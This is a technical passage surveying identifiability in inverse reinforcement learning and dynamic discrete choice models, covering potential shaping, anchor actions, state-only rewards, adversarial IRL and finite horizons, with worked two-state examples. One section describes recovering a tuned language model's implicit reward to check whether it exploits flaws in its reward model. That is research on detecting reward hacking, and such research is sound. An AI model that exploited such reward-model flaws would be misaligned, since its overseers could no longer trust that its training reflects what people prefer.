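The observer can therefore infer the size of the difference between two actions as well as its sign. In the earlier example, an expert chooses between two doors that both lead back to the same choice. When the expert always went right, the observer could not tell from the log whether a toll of 0.5 on the right-hand door would change its behaviour. If the expert instead goes right 80% of the time and $\lambda = 1$, going right must be worth $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ more than going left. All of that difference is immediate reward, because both doors lead to the same place. The toll would reduce the difference to 0.89, so the expert would go right 71% of the time.

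This prediction requires the toll and the reward to be in the same units. Behaviour does not separate the scale of the reward from $\lambda$, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. If both double, every $Q$ and $V$ doubles and the policy stays the same. The usual remedy is to set $\lambda = 1$ and express rewards in multiples of $\lambda$. An observer who knows only that the toll is half a dollar can't predict the response without learning what a dollar is worth in those units.

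Rare actions are also hard to estimate. If the expert takes an action on 10% of its visits to a state, 100 visits are enough to estimate the logarithm of that probability with a standard error of about 0.3. At a probability of 0.1%, the same precision requires about 11,000 visits. Under the model, the expert takes every action occasionally, but a real log may be too short to include them all. An action missing from the log has an estimated probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

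### One free number per state

The differences in $Q$ still combine immediate and future rewards. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much ambiguity this leaves. Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action a positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state. Their theorem is that exactly one reward makes $\pi$ the soft-optimal policy and $v$ its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

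Only one reward gives both the policy $\pi$ and the value function $v$. The policy formula gives $Q(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s)$, and by definition $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $r$ gives $r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')$.

It remains to check that this reward really produces $\pi$ and $v$. Insert $v$ on the right of the soft Bellman equation. The terms in the next state's value cancel, which leaves

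$$\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\frac{\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)}{\lambda}\Big)=\lambda\log\Big(e^{v(s)/\lambda}\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big)=v(s),$$

because the probabilities sum to 1. So $v$ solves the equation. Suppose another function $V$ solved it too, and let $D$ be the largest difference between $V$ and $v$ in any state. Replacing $v$ with $V$ changes each action value by at most $\gamma D$, and a smoothed maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs. Hence $D \le \gamma D$, and since $\gamma$ is below 1, $D$ must be zero. The value function is therefore $v$, and the policy formula returns $\pi$. (Cao and colleagues rule out a second solution with Jensen's inequality. The shorter argument here is the one Kang uses to show that the soft Bellman equation has a single solution.)

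Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the reward has $|S||A|$ entries. The policy has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The $|S|$ numbers left free are the values of $v$, one for each state. In an environment with 100 states and five actions, the reward has 500 entries and the behaviour fixes 400 combinations of them, so 100 numbers remain undetermined however long the log is.

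If two rewards with value functions $v$ and $v'$ fit the same behaviour, they differ by potential shaping with $g = v - v'$. The reward of a soft-optimal expert is therefore identifiable up to potential shaping when $\lambda$, $\gamma$ and the transition law are known. For a perfectly optimal expert, the feasible rewards also include an arbitrary penalty for every action the expert avoids. For a soft-optimal expert, the term $-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which the observer can measure, replaces that penalty.

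### Two rewards that differ once the exit closes

A small example shows how much the free numbers matter. There are two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying always keeps the expert in its current state, and moving always takes it to the other. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. The expert moves from A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.9, so it spends most of its time in B.

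The simplest choice is $v = 0$ in both states, which gives the reward $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, or the log-policy reward. If we keep $v(A) = 0 $ but set $v(B) = 10$, the reward for leaving B becomes $\log 0.1 + 10 - 0.9\times 0 = 7.70$, and the reward for staying there becomes $\log 0.9 + 10 - 0.9\times 10 = 0.89$. We call this the exit-bonus reward because it is highest for leaving B.

| State and action | Expert's probability | Log-policy reward | Exit-bonus reward |
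|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| A, move | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| B, stay | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| B, move | 0.1 | −2.30 | 7.70 |

The expert enters B at most opportunities and rarely leaves, even though the exit-bonus reward penalizes entering B and favors leaving. These immediate rewards therefore don't directly describe the expert's tastes. Leaving earns 7.70 at once but puts the expert in A, which is worth nothing from then on. Staying earns 0.89 and keeps the expert in B, which is worth $0.9\times 10 = 9$ after discounting. Staying is better by about 2.2, exactly as under the log-policy reward, so the expert chooses with the same probabilities under both rewards.

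If we now block the exit from B, both actions are still available there, but both leave the expert in B. Only the immediate rewards then matter to its choice in B, because the future is the same whichever action it takes. Under the log-policy reward, staying earns 2.2 more than moving, and the expert chooses "stay" 90% of the time. Under the exit-bonus reward, moving earns 6.8 more than staying, and the expert chooses "move" 99.9% of the time, repeatedly collecting the bonus for leaving while remaining in B. Because B now offers endless bonuses, the probability that the expert moves from A to B also rises, from 80% to 99.95%. Under the log-policy reward, that probability stays at 80%.

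Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what changes. If someone removes the action "move" from B instead of blocking the exit, both rewards imply that the expert moves from A to B 78% of the time. Van der Laan and colleagues show that all rewards that fit the old behaviour give the same prediction when actions are removed. The remaining actions lead where they did before, so the shaping terms still cancel along every path. The predictions also agree when a toll is added, provided its size in units of $\lambda$ is known. Blocking the exit changes where an action leads, so the shaping terms, which were calculated for the old destination, no longer cancel.

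Economists who model firms and consumers often settle the free part by setting one component of the payoff to zero. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed in 2014 that this convention biases predictions when the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues later extended the analysis to nearly every kind of prediction that applied work makes about a single decision-maker. They also found that the problem is worse when firms compete. The effects of a known addition to the payoff can be predicted for a single decision-maker, but not always in a game between several players.

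### The same equations from discrete choice

Dynamic discrete choice models explain the same variation without assuming that the expert values randomness for its own sake, which would be an odd assumption about Harold Zurcher deciding whether to replace a bus engine. Before each decision, the expert sees a private shock $\varepsilon_a$ to the payoff of each action and takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon_a$. For example, a mechanic might be free that day, which makes replacing an engine more convenient. The observer does not see the shocks, so the expert's choices look random even though each is the best one available.

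The standard model assumes that the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value of at most $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-(x-\delta)})$. Kang sets $\delta$ to about −0.577, which makes the average shock zero. To find the expert's value in a state, start with the probability that no action's total exceeds $x$. Because the shocks are independent, the probabilities multiply:

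$$\prod_a \exp\big(-e^{-(x-\delta-Q(s,a))}\big)=\exp\Big(-e^{-(x-\delta)}\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big).$$

This is again a Gumbel distribution, shifted by $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$. The average payoff of the best action is therefore $\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, which is the soft Bellman equation with $\lambda = 1$.

The choice probabilities come from the same calculation. Action $a$ wins at the value $x$ if its own total is $x$ and every other total is lower. Write $Z$ for $\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$ and $y$ for $e^{-(x-\delta)}$. Adding up over all $x$ gives

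$$\Pr(a\mid s)=\int_0^\infty e^{Q(s,a)}\,e^{-Zy}\,dy=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}},$$

which is the soft-optimal policy. For another $\lambda$, one multiplies the shocks by $\lambda$. Kang concludes that no log of states and actions can distinguish an expert who likes variety from one who responds to hidden Gumbel shocks.

Economists also reached the identification result first. In 1994 Rust showed that such models are generally not identified. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, then determined exactly what an observer must assume to identify the rewards. Their model has two periods and allows any continuous shock distribution, not just the Gumbel. The observer must fix the discount factor, the shock distribution, the current reward of one reference action and the value of that action in the next period. Exactly one set of rewards for the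 other actions then fits the data. If the observer fixes these quantities differently, some set of rewards still fits.

Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the theorem that rewards that fit the same behaviour differ only by potential shaping, although Magnac and Thesmar state it for two periods. The result in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2013) also covers an infinite horizon. One can choose an action in each state and set its reward to any number, and a formula then adjusts the other rewards so that the behaviour stays the same. This again leaves one free number per state. Researchers usually obtain a single reward by fixing those numbers by assumption, with what machine learning researchers call an anchor action.

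An observer also cannot tell from the data whether the decision-maker looks ahead at all, a point Magnac and Thesmar attribute to Charles Manski. The log-policy reward shows why, because its formula contains neither $\gamma$ nor the transition law. An expert who receives $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and ignores the future behaves exactly like an expert with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the exit-bonus reward. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods in machine learning, which make a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its total reward, tacitly assume such a short-sighted expert. To estimate the discount factor, an observer needs additional assumptions, such as the restrictions on payoffs in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) and *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025). If the observer already knows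 the discount factor, Cao and colleagues show that comparing the expert's behavior under a second known factor can help to recover the reward.

### The imitation gap without the reward

An imitator that stays in the expert's environment can compare policies without knowing the free numbers. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, the average of $v$ over the starting states, so the difference between two policies' returns is the same under every reward that fits. An observer can calculate this difference by using $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ in place of the true reward, as long as the transition law and the discount factor stay the same.

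The imitation gap is such a difference, but the log doesn't determine it, even in units of $\lambda$, because the gap depends on why the expert's choices vary. If the variation brings the expert no payoff that the observer cares about, only the reward counts. If hidden shocks cause the variation, the expert benefits from them, but an imitator who can't see them does not. Kang's formulas quantify this benefit. When the expert takes an action, the average shock to that action is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For an action that the expert takes 10% of the time, this is 2.30, because the expert takes it only when the shocks strongly favour it.

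The table gives the imitation gap in the two-state example for imitators that start in B and see no shocks. The gaps are the same under the log-policy reward and the exit-bonus reward.

| Imitator | Gap if only the reward counts | Gap if the shocks count too |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert's probabilities | 0 | 3.42 |
| Always takes the expert's more frequent action | −2.37 | 1.05 |

An imitator that always takes the expert's more frequent action does better than the expert if the expert's variation is noise, and worse if the variation is a response to real shocks. We cannot tell from the log which is the case, but either way, always taking the more frequent action is better here than copying the expert's probabilities.

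### A language model as the expert

The ambiguity is simpler when the expert makes a single decision and nothing follows from it. One example is a language model that developers have tuned to score well on a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The state is the prompt $x$, and the action is the whole response $y$. Developers usually start from a reference model $\pi_0$ and penalise the tuned model for departing from it. The tuned model $\pi_E$ then maximises

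$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

The penalty replaces the entropy bonus, and $\beta$ replaces $\lambda$. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, the two objectives would differ only by a constant. The same derivation as before gives $\pi_E(y\mid x) = \pi_0(y\mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

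$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

There is no next state, so the only part of the reward left undetermined is the term that depends on the prompt. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove in *IR3* that the reward in their version of this problem is identifiable up to one added constant per prompt. If tuning made one response 20 times as likely and another response to the same prompt half as likely, their rewards differ by $\beta\log 40$, about $3.7\beta$. These changes in likelihood don't determine whether either response scored higher than a response to a different prompt.

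One can also treat each token, or piece of a word, as a separate action. The ambiguity from shaping then returns, because behaviour does not show how the reward is divided among the tokens. If there is no discounting and the value after the last token is zero, summing the rewards over the response cancels every shaping term except the value at the prompt, so the total reward is again known up to a constant for each prompt.

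Beigi and colleagues want to learn what objective a tuned model has acquired, and in particular whether it exploits flaws in its reward model. They train a network to pick out the tuned model's response from a set that also contains four responses from the reference model. $Z(x)$ and the reference probabilities cancel in this comparison, so the method doesn't need to compute them. They tested it on Llama-2-7B models tuned with five known reward models. The recovered and known rewards ranked pairs of responses the same way in 84 to 88% of cases, and their rank correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89. The pairwise figure is easier to interpret if both responses answer the same prompt. A correlation pooled across prompts also depends on each prompt's constant, which the tuned model's behaviour does not determine.

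They then tuned new models on the recovered rewards. With GPT-4 as the judge, these models won 46 to 49% of comparisons with the original tuned models, where 50% would mean the judge favoured neither. In a separate comparison of methods, tuning on the recovered reward gave a win rate of 48.1%, while supervised training on the tuned model's responses gave only 38.5%. Direct preference optimisation gave 49.6%. This method trained the new model to prefer the tuned model's responses to the reference model's, without a separate reward network.

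## Assumptions about the reward that remove the ambiguity

Even unlimited data on a soft-optimal expert leave one number per state undetermined. With the entropy weight $\lambda$ set to 1, every reward that fits the behaviour has the form

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s'),$$

and the observer may choose the function $v$ freely. To arrive at a single reward, the observer has to add an assumption that only one $v$ satisfies, or only one up to an added constant. Economists usually assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. Machine learning researchers have also tried assuming that the reward depends only on the state, that it stays the same as a deadline approaches, or that it is a weighted sum of known features.

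### One action with a known reward

An anchor action is an action $a_s$ whose reward the observer knows in every state $s$. Researchers usually set that reward to zero. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with the theorem that an anchor determines all the other rewards, and proves it for an infinite horizon.

The first step is to compare every action with the anchor. The log-ratio of two actions' probabilities equals the difference between their action values, so once the observer knows the anchor's value in a state, it can calculate the value of every other action in that state.

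Step two finds the value function. The policy formula gives $Q(s,a_s)=V(s)+\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$. But the anchor earns nothing immediately, so its action value is also just the discounted value of the next state. Setting the two equal gives

$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

This is the value equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives reward $-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ at each step. Only $V$ is unknown, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has exactly one solution.

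Step three works backwards to the reward. The observer now has $V$, gets $Q$ from step one, and subtracts the future: $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$.

In the two-state example, where $\gamma=0.9$ and the expert moves from A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.9, suppose "stay" is the anchor, with reward zero. Staying leads back to the same state, so $V(A)=-\log 0.2/(1-0.9)=16.09$ and $V(B)=-\log 0.9/(1-0.9)=1.05$. The expert rarely stays in A, so moving out of A must have a high reward. The formula in step three gives a reward of 14.92 for moving out of A and −15.73 for moving out of B.

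The method fails if the expert never takes the anchor action in some state, because the logarithm becomes infinite. It is also sensitive to small errors in the anchor's probability. If the observer estimated that the expert stays in A 25% of the time instead of 20%, $V(A)$ would fall from 16.09 to 13.86, because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ multiplies the error in the logarithm by ten.

### Is an anchor only a normalisation?

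Kang calls the anchor assumption a "normalization, not a restriction", arguing that it fixes the location of the reward without limiting the preferences the model can represent. This is correct as a statement about fit, because step two has a solution for any positive expert probabilities. It also means that no behaviour can contradict or support an anchor.

Whether the choice is harmless depends on how the observer uses the reward. Suppose again that someone blocks the exit from B, so both actions lead back to B. The table compares four rewards that fit the original behaviour perfectly.

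| Assumption | Reward for "stay" in B | Reward for "move" in B | Predicted probability of "stay" in B after the exit closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" is worth 0 in both states | 0 | −15.73 | over 99.9999% |
| "Move" is worth 0 in both states | 1.21 | 0 | 77% |
| The two actions average 0 in each state | 0.97 | −0.97 | 87% |
| $v=0$ (the log-policy reward) | −0.11 | −2.30 | 90% |

After the change, the expert chooses "move" about once in seven million decisions if "stay" is the anchor, and almost one time in four if "move" is the anchor. The log-odds of "stay" are then $\log 9-0.9\,[v(B)-v(A)]$, where $\log 9$ comes from the data and $v(B)-v(A)$ comes from the anchor alone.

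The predictions depend on the assumption that the anchor is worth the same in both states. Whether that value is zero doesn't matter, because any other constant would add the same amount to every reward and leave all predictions unchanged. If staying in B were worth 1.5 more than staying in A, the predicted probability of "stay" would be 90%, and if it were worth 2 more, only 9%. An observer who picks an anchor for convenience cannot know which of these is right.

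Some predictions are the same whichever anchor is chosen. Two rewards that fit the old behaviour also predict the same new behaviour if and only if their difference is still potential shaping in the new environment. This condition holds when actions are removed and, as van der Laan and colleagues show, when the expert becomes more or less consistent in taking the better action. A new transition law or discount factor usually violates this condition, which explains the biased predictions that Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found and that Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues later analysed.

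Sometimes there is a good reason for the anchor. Kang's example is Harold Zurcher's bus depot, with "replace the engine" as the anchor. A new engine plausibly costs the same whatever the mileage on the old one, and the observer doesn't even need to know the price, because a constant is enough. The assumption would fail if the depot could sell old engines and got more for those with low mileage. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a more general condition, which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state:

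$$\sum_a \nu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=k(s),$$

where the observer chooses the weights $\nu$ and knows the function $k$. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor, and equal weights with $k=0$ give the third row of the table. If a separate data set records rewards for actions drawn with the probabilities $\nu$, the observer can estimate $k$ from it instead of assuming it.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

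An observer who doesn't know any action's reward may still be willing to assume that actions matter only because of where they lead. The reward is then a function $r(s)$, and the formula at the start of this section must give the same number for every action in a state. For any two actions $a$ and $b$ this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,b)\big]\,v(s').$$

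Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the behaviour if and only if some $v$ solves all these equations. There are usually more independent equations than unknowns, so this assumption, unlike an anchor, can be disproved from the log.

The assumption that the reward depends only on the state is false in the two-state example. The equation for state A requires $v(B)-v(A)=\log 4/0.9=1.54$, but the equation for state B requires $v(B)-v(A)=\log 9/0.9=2.44$. The expert can reach the same two states from A as from B, so if only the states mattered, it would choose B equally often from both. Instead, it goes to B 80% of the time from A and 90% of the time from B. With 400 visits to each state, that gap would be about four standard errors, so even a fairly short record of the expert's choices could rule out every state-only reward.

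When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, which in a sense makes the reward depend on the action as little as possible. Here it gives $v(B)-v(A)=1.99$. The resulting reward fits the behaviour, but in each state it is 0.41 higher for "stay" than for "move".

Even when a solution exists, it may not be unique. Cao and colleagues show that the state-only reward is identifiable up to an added constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the state, there is some state where the function's expected value at the next state depends on the action. The two-state environment meets this condition because staying and moving give the same expected value only if the function has equal values at A and B. Had the expert gone to B 80% of the time from both states, the observer could have concluded that the reward at B is 1.54 higher than at A.

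With deterministic transitions, the condition can be checked on a graph that links two states if the expert can reach both in one step from the same state. The reward is identifiable exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. For example, suppose a worker alternates between morning and evening shifts and has several choices in each. Morning states lead only to evening states, and evening states only to morning states, so no link joins a morning state to an evening state. With $\gamma=0.9$, adding 0.9 to the reward in every morning state and subtracting 1 in every evening state doesn't affect the worker's choices, because the discounted changes cancel over each day that starts with a morning. The choices therefore don't reveal whether the worker prefers mornings.

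The graph test can also fail when transitions are random. Suppose there are three states, bad, middling and good, with the same two actions in each. One action always leads to the middling state, and the other leads to the bad or the good state with equal probability. Links connect all three states, but adding 0, 1 and 2 to their respective rewards raises the expected next reward by 1 under either action, so behaviour doesn't change. Cao and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring each state to have at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. Here each state has only two such actions and three possible next states. When the requirement holds, the graph test works for random transitions too.

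### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine relied on the state-only assumption in 2017 when they introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Their aim was for a neural network to learn the split between reward and potential, so that the reward part would carry over to new environments. The method gives each observed transition a score

$$f(s,a,s')=\hat r(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s),$$

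where $\hat r$ is meant to become the reward and $h$ to absorb the shaping. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of an imitating policy $\pi$. The classifier's estimate of the probability that a transition came from the expert is

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Training alternates between adjusting $\hat r$ and $h$ so that the classifier makes fewer mistakes, and adjusting the policy to maximise the classifier's log-odds, which equal $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. On average, the policy is therefore trained to maximise the score $f$ plus an entropy bonus, as a soft-optimal expert does.

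Kang asks what this procedure has found when it works perfectly. By then the imitator behaves exactly like the expert, and the best possible classifier can only guess, so $D=1/2$ everywhere. It follows that $e^f$ equals the expert's policy and

$$f(s,a,s')=\log\pi_E(a\mid s).$$

This is the log-policy reward. An observer could have obtained it by estimating the expert's action probabilities directly, with no classifier or simulated transitions. The adversarial method could still add the division of $f$ into $\hat r$ and $h$, but that division is arbitrary if $\hat r$ may depend on the action, because for any $h$ one can choose an $\hat r$ that gives the same $f$.

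Kang proves that the division is correct under four conditions: the true reward and both learned functions depend only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, links connect all the states and every state has a predecessor, and training reaches the exact optimum. Let $\Delta=h-V$ be the error in the potential and $\delta=\hat r-r$ the error in the reward. Since the learned score and the true one agree at the optimum,

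$$\delta(s)-\Delta(s)+\gamma\,\Delta(s')=0$$

for every possible transition from $s$ to $s'$. If two states can both follow $s$, the equation forces $\Delta$ to be the same in both. Going along the links, $\Delta$ must be the same constant $c$ everywhere, so $\delta=(1-\gamma)c$ and the learned reward is off only by a constant.

The first condition fails in the two-state example because the score would have to satisfy the two contradictory equations from before. It therefore can't equal $\log\pi_E$, and training can only end in a compromise. Random transitions cause the same problem even if the true reward depends only on the state, because $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ doesn't depend on which next state occurs, whereas $h(s')$ generally does. In 2024, Zhan, Wu and colleagues addressed this by replacing $h(s')$ with its expected value under a learned model of the environment. Kang points out that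 the score can then fit the policy, but the split may still not be unique. The example with the bad, middling and good states shows how this can happen.

The links are also less common than they may seem. Kang notes that deterministic systems often lack them when few states offer a real choice. Cao and colleagues add that the original paper did not state precisely what role actions play in its version of the condition. In an environment with only one action, which can lead to any state, all states are linked, but the expert's behavior reveals nothing about the reward because the expert never has a choice. Kang, who has developed an estimator based on anchor actions, returns to anchors after this analysis because they require neither state-only rewards nor deterministic transitions. But the data can't reveal that an anchor is wrong, whereas they can reveal that the state-only reward assumed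 by the adversarial method doesn't fit.

### Rewards that stay the same until a deadline

So far we have assumed that the expert acts forever and uses the same policy throughout. An expert with a deadline changes its behaviour as the end approaches, and these changes give information about the reward if the reward itself stays the same.

Suppose the expert makes $T$ decisions and nothing that happens afterwards matters to it. At the last decision there is no future, so the ratio of two actions' probabilities reflects only their immediate rewards. At the decision before that, the same immediate rewards count, along with the value of the state in which the last decision will take place. Write $v(s)$ for that value. Subtracting one log-ratio from the other removes the immediate rewards:

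$$\log\frac{\pi_{T-2}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{T-2}(b\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{T-1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{T-1}(b\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,b)\big]\,v(s').$$

The right-hand side is the same as for state-only rewards, but here the reward may depend on the action.

In the two-state example, a deadline would let an observer distinguish the log-policy reward from the exit-bonus reward, which gives 7.70 for leaving B and 0.89 for staying there. If the expert is in B at its last decision before the deadline, it leaves 99.9% of the time under the exit-bonus reward and 10% of the time under the log-policy reward. If the observer saw the expert keep its usual probabilities until the deadline, only the log-policy reward, or that reward plus a constant, would fit.

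This works only if the observer knows what the final state is worth to the expert. If ending in B were worth 10 and ending in A were worth 0, the expert would also use its usual probabilities up to the end under the exit-bonus reward. An observer who wrongly assumed the final state didn't matter would then recover the wrong reward.

*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyses deterministic environments. Without discounting, the probability of a trajectory from a fixed starting state is proportional to $e$ raised to its total reward, so the observer learns every trajectory's total up to a common constant. Working out the individual rewards from these totals means solving a system of linear equations whose coefficients count how often each trajectory visits each state-action pair.

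Whether the system has a unique solution depends on the cycles in a graph that has a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. Kim and colleagues prove that, when every point can be reached from every other, a long enough horizon identifies the reward up to an added constant if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all the cycles. If all pairs are reachable at exactly step $T_0$ from some starting pair, a horizon of $2T_0$ is enough. A single state in which the expert can remain for a step satisfies the cycle condition, because it creates a cycle of length 1. For this reason, Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists inferring a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze to allow the mouse to stay in place.

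An example from Cao and colleagues has three states. State A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. An expert who starts in A and makes seven decisions can take these routes, among others.

| Route | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The three rows are linearly independent, so they provide enough equations to find the three unknown values of $v$. If C led back to A instead of B, every route of seven decisions would visit A four times and B and C a combined three times. Adding 3 to the reward in A and subtracting 4 in B and C would leave every route's total reward unchanged.

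Kim and colleagues left the case of random transitions open, but gave an example in which demonstrations can't determine the reward. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, the expert can't influence where it goes. One state could be worth 10 more than the rest without affecting the expert's choices.

Cao and colleagues' general condition has two parts, full access and full action-rank. Full access means that an expert acting at random could be in any state at the last decision. Full action-rank uses discounted expected visits instead of visit counts. Each possible sequence of actions gives a list of the expected visits to every state, and there must be as many linearly independent lists as there are states. If full access holds and the observer knows the reward for the final state, a reward that stays constant over time is identifiable up to an added constant if and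 only if full action-rank also holds.

The proof extends the subtraction above to the whole horizon. The soft Bellman equation holds for every action, including unlikely ones, so it can be applied along any sequence of actions from the start to the deadline. For each sequence, the expert's value at the start equals a known quantity plus the expected visits multiplied by $v$. Enough independent sequences determine $v$ up to a constant, and the last decision then gives the reward.

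### Rewards built from known features

Checking full action-rank directly would mean going through every sequence of actions. In a grid with four actions and a horizon of 15, that is over 200 million sequences. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, found a test whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They treat the rewards and the values at every step as unknowns and write one equation for each action, state and time the expert can reach:

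$$r(s,a)-V_t(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')=\log\pi_t(a\mid s).$$

A $5\times5$ grid with that horizon has 100 unknown rewards, 375 unknown values and at most 1,500 equations. If the equations have no solution, no time-constant reward explains the policy. If they have one, standard linear algebra gives all the changes to the reward that leave the policy unchanged. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when adding a constant is the only such change.

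Shehab and colleagues applied the test to grids in which a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the expert to a random neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. In an open grid, the reward was identifiable from any starting cell, but it stopped being identifiable when they removed the chance of staying in place. If the cells are coloured like a chessboard, every move then changes colour, so every cycle has even length, as in Kim and colleagues' failure case.

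They also added barriers. In one grid the expert started in a strip of cells that it could leave but never re-enter, and in another it started at the bottom of a left-hand column where every action led upwards. The reward wasn't identifiable in either grid. The ambiguity lay in the strip or the column, where the cells' rewards could change without affecting the expert's behaviour. In the column, this is because the expert has to pass through those cells whatever it does.

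Knowing the reward's features can remove the ambiguity that such behaviour leaves. Suppose the reward is $\sum_i w_i f_i(s,a)$, with known features $f_i$ and unknown weights $w_i$. The only remaining ambiguity then comes from policy-preserving changes that are themselves combinations of the features. In the grid with the column, Shehab and colleagues placed a burger joint and a charging station and used minus the walking distance to each as features. The reward became identifiable for every placement they tried. In three of the four placements they show, it was determined exactly, because no combination of the two distances was constant. In the fourth, it was determined up to an added constant. This happens, for example, when the landmarks are in opposite corners of the grid, because the two distances then always add up to 8.

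Features that duplicate potential shaping don't remove the ambiguity. If an expert acts forever and one feature is the discounted progress it makes towards a goal, changing that feature's weight only adds shaping, so the weight can't be inferred from the behaviour. A poor list of features can also exclude the true reward. In the two-state example, a reward whose only feature is being in B depends only on the state, so it can't fit. Adding a feature for moving gives an exact fit, with weights of 1.70 for each step that starts in B and −0.41 for each move. This is the earlier least-squares reward, up to a constant.

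The explanation that the expert likes B and finds moving a little tiresome may also seem the most natural so far. After the exit closes, this reward predicts that the expert chooses "stay" 60% of the time, which none of the four rewards in the earlier table predicts. The fit is exact, but it doesn't test the features, because two weights and two values are fitted to four probabilities. Two of those probabilities follow from the other two and the zero reward for staying in A that the features impose.

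### Confidence intervals for a normalised reward

An observer with a finite log also needs to know how accurate the recovered reward is. Van der Laan and colleagues developed an estimator with confidence intervals that doesn't restrict the reward to a formula with a few parameters. To use it, the observer fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state, as above, and chooses a quantity to estimate, such as a policy's return under the normalised reward.

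A direct approach would use machine learning to estimate the expert's policy and the transition law, compute the reward from them, and then compute the quantity. But flexible methods smooth their estimates, and the resulting bias can shrink too slowly for ordinary confidence intervals to be valid. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore add a correction, which is the average over the observed transitions of

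$$\alpha(s,a)-\sum_b\hat\pi(b\mid s)\,\alpha(s,b)+\beta(s,a,s').$$

The function $\alpha$ measures how sensitive the quantity is to errors in the logarithm of the policy, and $\beta$ does the same for the transition law. The terms in $\alpha$ average to zero if the estimated policy is right, and cancel most of the error it causes if it is slightly wrong. The remaining error involves products of estimation errors, which shrink faster than the errors themselves. When the policy and the transition law are estimated well enough, the final error is approximately normal, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trajectories, and has the smallest large-sample variance possible under the model.

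The theory requires a known discount factor and a minimum probability for every action. Anchor actions that the expert rarely takes are a problem because they can receive large weights. When the discount factor is zero, the formula for $\alpha$ divides by the anchor's probability, so an anchor that the expert takes 1% of the time can receive a weight of around 100.

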